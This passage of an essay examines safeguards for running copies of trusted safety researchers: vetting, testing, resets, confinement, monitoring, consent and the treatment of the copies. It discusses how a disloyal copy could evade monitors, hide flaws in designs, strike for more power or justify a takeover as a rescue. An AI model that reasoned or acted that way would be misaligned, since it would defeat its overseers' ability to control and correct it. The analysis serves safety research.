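Brazil's mayors provide more evidence on this. They can serve only two terms in a row and few return after a break, so most second-term mayors, unlike first-term mayors, don't have another election to lose. In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, Ferraz and Finan (2011) used reports from a government programme that chose municipalities by lottery and sent 10 to 15 auditors to each for about a week. Auditors linked 5.5% of the money they examined to corruption in the 270 municipalities with first-term mayors, and 7.4% in the 206 with second-term mayors.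 After adjusting for differences between the mayors and between the municipalities, Ferraz and Finan estimated that corruption was 27% lower under first-term mayors.

Ferraz and Finan can't entirely rule out that second-term mayors had simply had more practice at stealing, as the Indian politicians described earlier may have had. But the gap between first- and second-term mayors remained when they compared mayors with equal political experience. They also found little gap in places with local media or a public prosecutor, which practice alone wouldn't explain. It seems that mayors behave better if they fear the voters or the courts, and that one fear can partly substitute for the other.

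Later evidence is weaker. In *Reelection Incentives and Corruption*, Dahis, Mattsson and Sales (2025) used a language model to read all 2,197 audit reports from 2003 to 2015. First-term mayors were again less corrupt, but the difference was smaller and was statistically significant on only one of three measures. It was clear in the period Ferraz and Finan studied, close to zero from 2005 to 2012, and large again from 2013 to 2015. Dahis and colleagues think prosecutions partly explain this pattern. Mayors elected in 2004 and 2008 were more likely to face legal action than those elected in 2000 or 2012, which would have restrained both first-term and second-term mayors and narrowed the gap.

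If the overseers are going to delete an emulated researcher on Friday anyway, it has almost nothing to lose from a monitor's report on Thursday. Short runs limit the damage that a disloyal copy can do, but they also take away its reason to fear being caught. Overseers could restore some of that reason by offering longer runs to copies with clean records, though this would give the copies more time to drift. They could also apply the penalty to the saved state, so that one offence would end the use of every copy made from it. That would deter a researcher who cared about its other copies, but it would also give every monitor from the same saved state a strong reason not to report offences.

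### Whether a colleague would speak up

A monitor who sees an offence still has to report it, and people are less willing to do this than they expect. In a 2012 experiment by Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange, an experimenter asked 149 students in Amsterdam to write an enthusiastic message recruiting others for a study that was clearly likely to harm them. The students could report the experimenter to an ethics committee by filling in a form in the next room. About 77% wrote the message, 14% refused, and 9% made a report. When the researchers described the situation to 138 other students, nearly two-thirds said they would have reported the experimenter.

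The students had met the experimenter minutes earlier and nobody had encouraged them to complain, so a monitor appointed for the purpose should be considerably more likely to speak up. But overseers shouldn't rely on a candidate's assurance that they would report a colleague, let alone a copy of themselves. They also shouldn't rely on researchers who aren't monitors to come forward unprompted. In nearly all the computer sabotage cases that Bunn and Sagan cite, somebody had noticed worrying behaviour beforehand, but the sabotage still happened.

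Olken's comment forms suggest one reason people hold back. The forms made villagers more likely to act on corruption, such as by demanding the money back or asking for an investigation, though they didn't bring more of it to light at the meetings. Villagers took such action at about 3% of meetings overall, and the forms raised the chance by 1.5 percentage points. Olken thinks villagers had been unsure whether to side with a critic, and the forms let them see how many others agreed. A copy that had doubts about a colleague might stay silent for the same reason. The overseers could help by asking every copy the same question privately and publishing the totals.

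Copies of one person would be harder to identify as informants than ordinary colleagues. In an office, the accused can often guess from the wording who complained. Copies of the same researcher would all write in the same style, so an offender could identify the informant only by considering which copies could have known what the complaint revealed.

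## Consent, treatment and resentment

Under the safeguards described so far, overseers would lie to an innocent researcher, lock it up, read everything it writes and delete it. This would not harm software that feels nothing, but an emulation of a person's brain may well be a person too. Even overseers who cared only about their own safety would have to consider how the emulation might react.

### What the safeguards do to the copy

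Bradley and Saad argue that making an emulated mind safe would probably also involve mistreating it. They imagine Emma, an emulation that a company builds from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company lets Emma believe she has escaped. If she then behaves badly, it erases her memory, adjusts her mind and tests her again. Bradley and Saad count ten wrongs. The company creates her for its own purposes, destroys many copies of her, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her, watches her constantly, exploits her labour, confines her, stunts her abilities and gives her no political voice. To justify its actions, the company would have to answer all ten charges and show that it hasn't overlooked any others.

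Copying a trusted researcher would avoid some of this. Emma starts as an incoherent average of many brains, so the company spends millions of subjective years shaping her values. A copied researcher would already have values that the overseers liked, and they would have much less reason to brainwash it. They might still create and discard faulty emulations before they got a good one, which Carboncopies lists among the ethical problems of the field. And four of the safeguards closely resemble what happens to Emma:

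| Safeguard | Bradley and Saad's objection | A possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | It is wrong to deceive someone on this scale, and not for her own benefit | The original agreed to surprise tests |
| Confinement | It is wrong to imprison an innocent person, however free she is inside | Governments quarantine innocent people to protect others |
| Surveillance | Constant monitoring of behaviour and thought resembles life in an extreme totalitarian state | The copy knows about it and accepted it before the scan |
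| Deletion | It is wrong to destroy a person without an excuse such as self-defence | The saved state survives |

The quarantine reply is partly persuasive, but a quarantine usually ends within weeks, while overseers might confine a researcher for as long as it existed. Self-defence is a poor justification for deleting a researcher. Bradley and Saad compare destroying Emma to assassinating innocent scientists for having dangerous abilities, and add that a company can hardly claim self-defence against a danger it created. A paused copy is as harmless as a deleted one, so overseers would rarely need to delete anyone to protect themselves.

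They also couldn't make up for the treatment by giving the copy a pleasant life. Bradley and Saad quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who points out that supporting a colleague's pay rise doesn't entitle you to steal $1,000 from her. Being kind to one copy does even less to make up for the treatment of another that is already gone.

The overseers' best defence is that everyone might die if they don't use the copies. Bradley and Saad don't rule this out, but they note that people have excused many atrocities by pointing to the benefits for their own group. If every developer mistreats its emulations for fear that a less scrupulous rival will win, the developers together create the race they fear. The front runner has a special duty not to make the race worse. Salamon's case for copying researchers assumes that the front runner has years to spare, and the front runner could use some of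 that time to treat the copies better.

Mistreating a copy is a serious risk even if overseers doubt that it has any interests to harm. Bradley and Saad think it would be reasonable to put the chance that Emma is conscious and has moral interests at 50% or more, and unreasonable to put the chance that her interests matter as much as a person's below 1%. If deleting a copy that is a person amounts to killing someone, overseers who deleted a copy after each of 3,000 tests would be taking a 1% chance of killing 3,000 people.

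A learned imitation is less likely than a brain emulation to be a person, but if it has interests, they are harder to identify. Bradley and Saad warn that an unfamiliar kind of mind might suffer in ways people can't imagine. Asking an imitation about its interests would help very little, because its developers trained it to say what the original would have said.

### Whether the original's consent binds the copy

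An emulation would remember agreeing to all this. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) tentatively proposes that if an AI can give informed consent, nobody should make it work without that consent. Emma can't easily consent, because the company shapes her mind before it asks her. A researcher could consent before the scan, as an adult whose mind nobody had altered.

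It is less clear that this consent would still count afterwards. Inverse's *Brain Emulations Pose Three Massive Moral Questions and a Scarily Practical One* quotes a writer named Cerullo, who argues that a person's identity can branch into several copies, each continuous with the original. If so, every copy made the promise. But someone who volunteers for a medical trial can usually withdraw, and a copy that is the same person would have that right too. If the copy is somebody else, the original had no authority to promise on its behalf. Either way, the original's consent doesn't settle what overseers may do to a copy that now refuses.

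Military service is the best counterexample, since soldiers who enlist usually can't leave just because they have changed their minds. But enlistment has an end date, and armies don't kill soldiers who reach it.

Consenting to a thousand copies is also different from consenting to one. Suppose 1 in 100 copies would come to regret the agreement. A single copy would probably be content, but among 1,000 copies about ten would want to leave. A candidate who asks "Would I mind this?" is likely to picture a typical copy and forget those ten. The candidate may also picture doing important research, when many of the copies would exist only as test subjects. Bradley and Saad think it would be wrong to create copies of Emma just for testing, even if those copies wanted nothing more.

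Bostrom and Shulman warn that consent can't reliably protect even a mind as capable as a human adult. If employers want compliant workers, they could copy one unusually compliant individual into an enormous exploited underclass. Overseers of a research project would be tempted to select for compliance even without a market, because frequent resets work best on someone who doesn't mind them. If they searched for such a person, that person's agreement wouldn't be evidence that the terms were decent. The other candidates' answers would be more informative. If 150 out of 200 refused the terms, the overseers should probably change them.

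Overseers could also start one copy, explain the tests, the speed and the resets, and let it decide whether the project should go ahead. They could say that some events would be staged without saying which. This would reduce safety only slightly, because a safety researcher would expect staged events anyway. After the tests, they could tell a sample of copies what had really happened and ask whether they would still have agreed. Because the treatment mainly benefits others, Bradley and Saad would demand strong evidence of consent, as doctors do from someone who offers a kidney to a stranger.

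### Whether a reset is a death

In an online argument over the proposal to reset a "Gandhi-Einstein" every subjective hour, one commenter thought the resets amounted to mass murder. The proposer agreed that the idea was hideous and immoral, and said he would consider it only because everyone else's lives were at stake. Someone else found it harder to judge whether a reset would be murder, because the upload starts up again immediately with some of its memories missing. A reset might be more like altering a patient's memory while the patient is in suspended animation.

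Several people were willing to be the upload. One wanted to do a few shorter trials first, and to be in a good mood when the overseers saved the state that every run would restart from. Another suggested finding someone enlightened in the Buddhist sense, who would have stopped believing in a permanent self and so wouldn't dread the resets. A more sceptical commenter asked what would stop the upload from deciding that it disliked the overseers, since even Gandhi might object to being treated like this.

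Someone who thinks of a reset as amnesia should prefer short runs, while someone who thinks of it as death should prefer long ones. Dividing 1,000 subjective years into one-hour runs requires about 8.8 million resets, each of which erases an hour. One-year runs require only 1,000 resets, but each erases a year. If a reset is amnesia, the short runs are better because losing an hour is trivial and losing a year is not. If it is death, the long runs are better because they kill far fewer people. Philosophers are unlikely to settle which view is right before anyone builds an emulation, so it might be best for overseers to let the person whose copies they will reset decide, though that person's opinion could change during a long run.

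### Whether harsh treatment causes disloyalty

Wyeth, who debated uploading with Dai, thinks a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original. But he can imagine one turning on an original who forced it to work constantly for no reward. It might break out of confinement and try to take back the life it regarded as its own. Wyeth says he would not exploit his own emulation, and doesn't think he would scheme against his original if he were the emulation, even if he ran much faster. He makes an exception for torture, which he thinks could turn almost any emulation against its original.

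This is one person's prediction about himself, and it concerns an original and a copy who share a past. If the original did not survive the scan, the copy might feel no particular affection for its overseers, which would give them even more reason to treat it well.

Roger Dearnaley, in *3. Uploading*, expects almost any upload to resent being treated badly. He argues that an accurate copy of a human will have human desires and will be upset if people treat it as a slave or a second-class citizen, whatever it runs on. He thinks people who knew they would be treated this way wouldn't upload themselves, except perhaps to escape death, and would campaign for the rights of uploads while still alive. He concludes that society must either prevent uploading or give uploads human rights, as far as it can.

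He proposes that all the copies of one person share one vote, one set of human rights and one unit of moral worth. This would stop anyone from winning an election by copying themselves. But each of 1,000 copies would have a thousandth of a vote, which might feel much like the second-class status he warns about. The rule also seems to imply that hurting 1,000 copies is no worse than hurting one. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience, so on their view 1,000 copies in pain would be 1,000 times as bad as one.

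In the comments on his post, Dearnaley argues that a technologically advanced society can't safely have even a few very disaffected people with the skill to do enormous damage. A commenter replied that troublemakers among the uploads could simply be powered down, or copied less often. That would work against a copy that complains openly, but not against one that says nothing and puts a hidden flaw in its next design.

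Research on ordinary workplaces gives some support to the worry about resentment. Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, first surveyed over 100 American employees. Those whose employers monitored them were more likely to ignore instructions, damage property, steal equipment and work slowly on purpose. The survey can't show that monitoring caused this, since employers may monitor people because they misbehave. So Thiel and colleagues gave tasks to another 200 employees, told half that they were under electronic surveillance, and offered everyone a chance to cheat. The employees who were told this cheated more.

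Thiel and colleagues (*Stripped of agency*, 2023) think monitoring makes people feel less responsible for what they do. Monitored participants were more likely to say that the person in charge of the surveillance was responsible for their behaviour. Fair treatment weakened the effect. Monitored participants cheated less if the administrator treated them respectfully and they received the money they had been promised.

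These were small acts of dishonesty in a short experiment, very different from a takeover. Monitoring also works in some settings. Thiel and colleagues cite evidence that it deters theft by restaurant workers, and Olken found that the promise of an audit reduced theft from Indonesian road projects. They suggest that monitoring works best when it targets a particular offence and punishment follows quickly, as when a shop worker knows that a camera covers the till.

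Tripwires for acts like self-alteration fit that description, so they should be fairly safe to use, but reading everything a researcher writes does not fit it. A reviewer often can't tell whether a new training method contains a deliberate flaw, and has to rely partly on the researcher's conscience. If constant surveillance made the researcher feel that ensuring honesty was the reviewer's job, it would weaken that conscience where the overseers most need it.

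Careful selection could make resentment more dangerous. Overseers would look for someone with a strong sense of right and wrong, who might bear harsh treatment personally but be appalled to see it done to 1,000 others. A copy of that person could see a takeover as a rescue, and would have a good argument for that view if the copies were being mistreated.

Harsh terms would also affect who applied. According to Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance*, a 2017 study by Holt, Lang and Sutton found that people may be less likely to accept a job at a company that monitors heavily, and regard it as less ethical. The usual justifications for monitoring didn't improve their opinion. Preventing a catastrophe is a better justification than most employers have, but the overseers might still lose sensible candidates and keep desperate or fanatical ones.

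### Terms of service

Better terms, such as pay, could make mistreatment less likely and give the copies less to resent. Giving a copy money directly would be dangerous, but the overseers could pay a pension to the original's family or a sum to a charity named before the scan. Bostrom and Shulman suggest compensating AI systems for the restrictions placed on them for public safety, ideally once the need for intense precautions has passed. A copy that expected to benefit later would have something to lose by misbehaving now. But if payment depended on these particular overseers, the copies would have a reason to keep them in power, so an independent trustee should hold the money. Bradley and Saad doubt that any payment would be fair to a worker who can't look for another job. They compare it to paying prisoners, which is better than not paying them but doesn't make their situation just.

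Limited service would barely reduce safety if it only capped the length of each run, since overseers have their own reasons for keeping runs short. A cap on the whole appointment would reduce safety more. If the agreement let overseers start new runs for only ten calendar years, they might have to replace a researcher who had passed thousands of tests with an untested one, just as a rival was about to release a dangerous system.

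Overseers could also give every run the right to stop at any time. This might make the project safer, because an unhappy copy could leave instead of taking revenge, and a stopped copy can't hurt anyone. But the right would weaken the loyalty tests, because a disloyal copy that suspected a trap could ask to stop and so avoid failing. If 1,000 of 3,000 test runs ended with a request to stop, the overseers would have only 2,000 results, and the missing runs might well be the ones that would have failed. Copies of one person could also all stop together at a critical moment and demand more power before they went back to work. Overseers would be less exposed to such a strike if they had copied several people.

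If the overseers stored copies instead of deleting them, the copies might be run again one day. Bostrom and Shulman recommend saving the final state of each run of the most advanced AI systems, and think it may be reasonable to spend about 0.1% of the budget on this. At the prices estimated for early emulations, an eight-hour working day would cost $32,000 to $128,000, so 0.1% would be $32 to $128. If that didn't pay for storing the full state, the overseers could keep the original saved state and a record of all the inputs to the run, including any random numbers, and reconstruct the final state later by running the whole day again. But if Bostrom and Shulman are right that a second run doubles the experience, a copy that had suffered in a test would have to suffer again before anyone could help it.

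Storing the researchers is less safe than it first appears. With 1,000 copies at a thousandfold speed-up and runs of one subjective year, the overseers would add a million stored researchers every calendar year. Some would have failed loyalty tests or come to hate the project, and a thief could start any of them. The overseers would have to guard them all for decades. If they also promised to revive the researchers, they would eventually have to release the dangerous ones too, unless the promise depended on good behaviour.

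Overseers could instead let copies retire and live at human speed. Gizmodo, reporting on Anders Sandberg's work, raises the question of whether emulations have a right to run in real time so they can take part in ordinary society. If hardware costs are proportional to speed, as Hanson expects, each retired copy would cost a thousandth as much as a working one. But a million retired copies would need as much hardware as the entire workforce, and the project would reach that number after one calendar year. Retired copies would also need contact with the outside world for their retirement to be worth much, which would defeat the purpose of confining them.

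These terms would be worth little if nobody enforced them. Bostrom and Shulman recommend that the largest AI organisations appoint someone to represent the interests of digital minds. Bradley and Saad think that such an officer may be necessary but would be far from enough. To be useful, the officer would have to hear from copies without the overseers filtering what they said, but a disloyal copy would see a sympathetic listener as a means of escape. The overseers could reduce that risk by letting the officer order a pause or a better test procedure, but not start a run or take anything out of the laboratory.

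## Judging the safeguards together

Overseers who used every safeguard would have five layers of protection: vetting, testing, limits, confinement with tripwires, and monitoring. Suppose each layer misses 10% of the cases that would end in disaster if nothing stopped them. If the layers fail independently of one another, the share of cases that gets past all five is

0.1⁵ = 1 in 100,000.

But suppose that one case in 100 has a cause that defeats every layer at once. Then the share is

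0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 1 in 100.

The risk is a thousand times higher than the overseers thought, and improving the layers would hardly reduce it. Even if they halved the miss rate of all five layers, about 1 in 100 cases would still get through.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply this reasoning to methods of making AI systems behave well. They compared seven methods against seven conditions that might make them fail, and tentatively found that the cheapest methods fail under nearly all the same conditions. They conclude that a method that fails differently from the rest can be worth more than a more reliable one. For example, if a sixth layer misses only 1% of ordinary cases but shares the common cause of failure, 1 case in 100 still gets through, compared with 1 in 200 if the layer misses half of all cases but is immune to the common cause.

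### Why a common cause is hard to notice

Overseers who checked the layers one at a time would probably miss the problem. Each layer would let through 10.9% of cases instead of 10%, which anyone might put down to chance. The common cause shows up only in how later layers deal with the cases that earlier ones have missed:

| Layer | Chance of missing a case that got this far, if layers are independent | The same chance, with a common cause in 1% of cases |
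|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 10.9% |
| Second | 10% | 18% |
| Third | 10% | 55% |
| Fourth | 10% | 92% |
| Fifth | 10% | 99% |

Overseers could look for this pattern by staging offences and sending each one through all the later layers, even if an early layer had already caught it. But to confirm that only 1 in 100,000 gets past every layer, they would need to stage about 300,000 offences without a single miss. If each took a working day, this would cost $9.6 billion to $38 billion at the prices estimated for early emulations. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, argue similarly in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently at the extreme reliability life-critical software needs.

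There is good evidence against that assumption. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked 27 students at two universities to write the same anti-missile program without discussing it. In 1984 they ran every program on a million test cases, and 23 of the programs were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the tests, about ten times the 126 or so that their individual failure rates would predict, and eight programs failed on two of the tests.

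The students had made some of the same mistakes. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that ordinary testing may remove each person's careless slips and leave the misconceptions that people share. Similarly, after thousands of tests and corrections, a copied safety researcher's remaining weaknesses might mostly be ones that the testers share, since they all come from the same small field.

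A disloyal researcher would make matters worse by looking for a common cause of failure. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests several independent layers of defence for general-purpose AI, but considers this approach unlikely to be enough alone because the approach focuses on preventing accidents. In an accident, several layers happen to fail at once, but a researcher who understood the safeguards could search for a plan that got past all of them, even if 99 out of 100 other plans would fail.

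### Four likely common causes

A wrong theory of what power does could weaken every layer. Overseers who believe that power corrupts people gradually will increase a copy's power in small steps, reset it before it has changed much, and tell the monitors to look for a slow decline. If conduct instead collapses at some threshold, as in Bendahan and colleagues' model, the tests may stop just short of the threshold and the monitors will wait for a trend that never appears. The overseers would be safer if they based different layers on different theories, such as resets that assume slow corruption and spending limits that assume sudden betrayal.

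Identical copies are another common cause, and research on language models gives an idea of how serious it could be. If the errors of N copies have an average correlation of ρ, then

number of independent minds they are worth = N ÷ [1 + (N − 1) × ρ].

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.68 between agents running on the same model, so ten agents were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. By the same formula, a million agents would be worth less than 1.5.

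Using models from different companies may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment using 48 AI-written programs, which again often failed together. Emulations of different people would presumably vary more than this, but learned imitations might not if developers built them all on similar models.

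The overseers might also come to depend on the researchers' advice. They could ask a copy whom to scan next, how to disguise the tests, what the tripwires should detect, and whether a colleague's proof covers the right cases. Each question is sensible, because nobody knows more about the subject than the researchers do, but the answers would let one mind influence all five layers.

Nuclear engineers have long dealt with a similar problem. Power plants keep several copies of important equipment in case one fails, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) warns that something in the surrounding organisation, such as poor maintenance, can make all the copies fail. When one machine fails, plant operators often argue that the cause was isolated because the others still work. The NRC doesn't accept this as proof, because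 the same poor maintenance may not have broken the others yet. Similarly, if overseers catch one copy of an emulated researcher cheating and the other copies pass the same test, the overseers should still ask who designed the test and what else that person or copy had influenced.

Finally, a race could loosen all the layers together. Dung and Mai count unwillingness to pay for safety among the conditions that can defeat several methods. Shulman expected fierce competition to push people into altering emulations to make them more productive, even at some risk of insanity or changed values. Smaller compromises also add up, because the miss rates multiply. Suppose the overseers hear that a rival is catching up, so they shorten the interviews, run fewer tests, allow longer runs, hurry the reviews and cut the number of monitors. If each layer then misses 20% of cases instead of 10%, the share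 that gets past all five rises by a factor of

2⁵ = 32,

although no single change looked reckless.

### Which layer would catch each failure

Five layers is also too generous a count, because most of them do little against any particular way for loyalty to fail:

| How loyalty fails | Layer with the best chance | Next best | Layers that help least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior ambition | Vetting | Monitors copied from other people | Resets, which restore the ambition |
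| Dormant trait | Testing | Monitors copied from other people | Vetting, which has nothing to find |
| Corruption by power | Resets | Monitors from an older saved state | Vetting and early tests, which come before the change |
| Sincere takeover | Confinement | Monitors who hold different views | Vetting, which may favour it, and resets, which may repeat it |

If vetting misses an ambition the person already had, testing is less likely than vetting to catch it, since someone who has hidden an ambition for twenty years can probably hide it for another week. The overseers would then have to rely mainly on monitors copied from other people.

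Testing is more likely to catch a dormant trait, because the copy doesn't know it has anything to hide. But if the trait appears only when the copy has more power than testers dare to give it, it will first show during real work. How much harm it does will then depend on the limits on the copy's resources and on whether a monitor without the same trait notices.

Resets are the main defence against corruption by power, though they may erase the corruption before anyone detects it. They work only if the overseers keep the runs short, but an experienced researcher is so useful that the overseers will always be tempted to let a run continue.

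If only two layers are effective against each kind of failure, and each layer misses 10% of cases, then 1 case in 100 gets through even if the layers fail independently. Confinement and limits reduce the damage in every row of the table, but neither makes a harmful design safe once the overseers have decided to build it.

### The takeover that seems justified

Honest and principled people may find a takeover easier to justify than others would. A person who simply wants power knows that others would object to that motive, but one who expects a catastrophe can honestly describe a takeover as a duty and see the rule against it as one that any decent person would break in an emergency. Dearnaley warns in *3. Uploading* that even a very moral person with superhuman abilities risks becoming an autocrat who micromanages everyone else.

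Suppose that eight months into a run, a copy becomes convinced that the AI system its overseers are about to release will kill everyone. The copy passed its tests because it hadn't yet thought of the argument that convinced it, and thinking doesn't set off a tripwire. Neither a reset nor a monitor copied from the same person is likely to help. Confinement is the only safeguard that doesn't depend on what anybody believes, though the copy can still try to persuade a reviewer.

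The copy has a good reason to doubt itself, however honest it is. Suppose that 1 release plan in 100 really would be catastrophic, and that the copy recognises 90% of catastrophic plans but also mistakes 5% of harmless plans for catastrophic ones. When it is convinced that a plan is catastrophic, the chance that it is right is

0.01 × 0.9 ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15%.

These figures are invented, but false alarms will outnumber real ones whenever catastrophic plans are rare and the copy is even slightly prone to mistakes. Agreement among a thousand copies of the same person adds very little evidence. A researcher could accept this argument before the scan and promise never to act alone on such a conviction.

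The promise might not hold, because a 15% chance that everyone will die is still enormous. A copy that thought a takeover would be less dangerous than that could compare the two risks and go ahead. Yudkowsky's rule against seizing power is therefore safer than comparing risks, because it applies even when a takeover really would help.

For the overseers, the same 15% is a strong reason to delay the release and have outsiders examine the plan. An honest copy would probably object openly before it started to scheme. If the overseers had a record of taking objections seriously, the copy would have less reason to go beyond objecting. Its argument for a takeover would be much stronger if they had ignored three earlier warnings that turned out to be correct.

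### Power for the overseers

The safeguards move power from the copies to their overseers. Whoever holds the saved states can decide how many researchers exist, what they work on and what they know about the outside world, and can delete any who object. If this power corrupts an overseer, nobody can restore that person to an earlier state, as they could a copy.

Shulman warned that the methods for producing trustworthy copies could also support a permanent tyranny. A government with a loyal saved state could start a copy to watch each resident. It could use these copies to stop people from making weapons of mass destruction, but also to make opposition impossible. Shulman counted permanent totalitarianism as an existential risk, one that could ruin humanity's future without causing extinction.

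Safeguards meant to stop disloyal copies could help a disloyal overseer. If an overseer asked a copy to help plan a coup, confinement would keep the copy from warning the public. If the copy refused, the overseer could reset it to erase its memory of the request. The overseer could also remove the loyalty test that rewards such a refusal. The copies would need a way to raise an alarm that no single overseer could block, like the one Shulman gives each member of his joint monitoring teams.

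Splitting control among several people would help too. Suppose the project has five keyholders, any one of whom can pause a run, but three must agree to start one. If each has an independent 10% chance of being willing to misuse the copies, the chance that at least three are willing is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%,

compared with 10% for a single keyholder. But if there is also a 5% chance that one company or government secretly controls all five, the total is about 5.8%. The keyholders have a common-cause problem of their own, and an overseer who fears that another faction will seize the copies has a motive to seize them first.

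At the workshop that Wiley summarised, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel asked whether a few wise people or the public should oversee AI. He noted that a few corporate and military leaders are already in charge, but that nobody chose them for their wisdom, and he preferred a more democratic approach. Wiley doubted that this would be safer, because a majority can oppress minorities. Public control would also be too slow for daily decisions, but the public could decide what the copies may work on and who may hold the keys. Those decisions matter most for preventing a tyranny.

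### Whether aligned AI has to come first

Dearnaley doubts that human overseers could control uploads at all. He argues that people often confuse having human values with caring about other humans. Stalin had human desires, but they didn't make him good for the Soviet people. A fully aligned agent would want to survive only so that it could keep helping others, and not even very good parents are that selfless. Societies therefore rely on police and courts, which work, though imperfectly, because criminals are about as capable as everybody else. To control uploads that could make themselves much smarter, Dearnaley wants a legal system run by an aligned superintelligence at least twice as smart as the smartest of them. He therefore thinks people should address the dangers of uploading by aligning AI, instead of hoping to use uploads to align AI.

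This seems to assume that the problem the copies are supposed to work on is already solved. If overseers had an aligned superintelligence, they could ask it to do the research and wouldn't need to copy anyone. A commenter on Dearnaley's post asks what people should do if they are stuck on alignment, can upload a brain, and have only fallible human enforcement to prevent a rogue AI. The commenter would edit, monitor and experiment on an upload, but admits this is "pretty dystopian". Editing would also make the original vetting much less informative, because the overseers would no longer be running the person they chose.

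Dearnaley can accept that the police he wants don't exist yet and conclude that nobody should upload anyone until they do. So the objection shows only that his condition would rule out the plan, not that the condition is wrong. A better reply is that he is mostly worried about a whole society of uploads competing to improve themselves, where the winner ends up running everything. A laboratory with ten copies running at five times human speed and a ban on self-alteration is far easier to police. He looks much closer to being right about a thousand copies at a thousand times human speed, because the only monitors fast enough would be other uploads or AI systems that somebody would already have to trust.

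### Better than the alternatives

Defenders of copying can accept that the safeguards are flawed and argue that other options are worse. According to *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, running human researchers faster resembles OpenAI's plan for an automated alignment scientist, but an upload that began as a person might be more reliably aligned than a language model. On this view, the safeguards only need to be better than the alternatives available at the time.

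A simple calculation shows how good they would have to be. Let A be the risk of catastrophe without the copies, r the risk that would remain if the copies stayed loyal and finished their work, and f the chance that the safeguards fail and cause a catastrophe. Copying researchers reduces the total risk only if

f + (1 − f) × r < A, or in other words f < (A − r) ÷ (1 − r).

If the alternative is a reckless race with a 20% risk, and the copies' work would cut this to 10%, the plan is worthwhile if the safeguards have less than an 11% chance of failing. If the copies would cut the risk only to 19%, that chance must be below 1.2%. If a long pause, which Wei Dai would prefer, could reduce the risk to 5%, even perfect safeguards couldn't justify using copies whose work left it at 10%. People who agree about the safeguards can therefore disagree about the plan because they expect different things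 to happen without it.

Brain emulation is probably decades away, and other developers could use the computing power and knowledge of the brain it requires to build advanced AI first. At the same workshop, Tallinn said that using emulation to keep up with AI would be like helping horses compete with cars. Learned imitations of trusted researchers could be ready much sooner, but to be worth using, they would have to be safer than the language-model agents that already do safety research. Today's digital twins only weakly resemble real people, which gives little reason to expect that such imitations would be safer.

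The comparative defence becomes more persuasive as the alternatives get worse, so a race makes it easier to excuse poor safeguards. Each project that uses the defence also makes the race more dangerous and gives its rivals a better excuse. The people who want to start the copies would usually make the comparison, and they might well ask the copies to help estimate the risk of stopping. Overseers should get that estimate before the first run, from people who would lose nothing if the project never went ahead.
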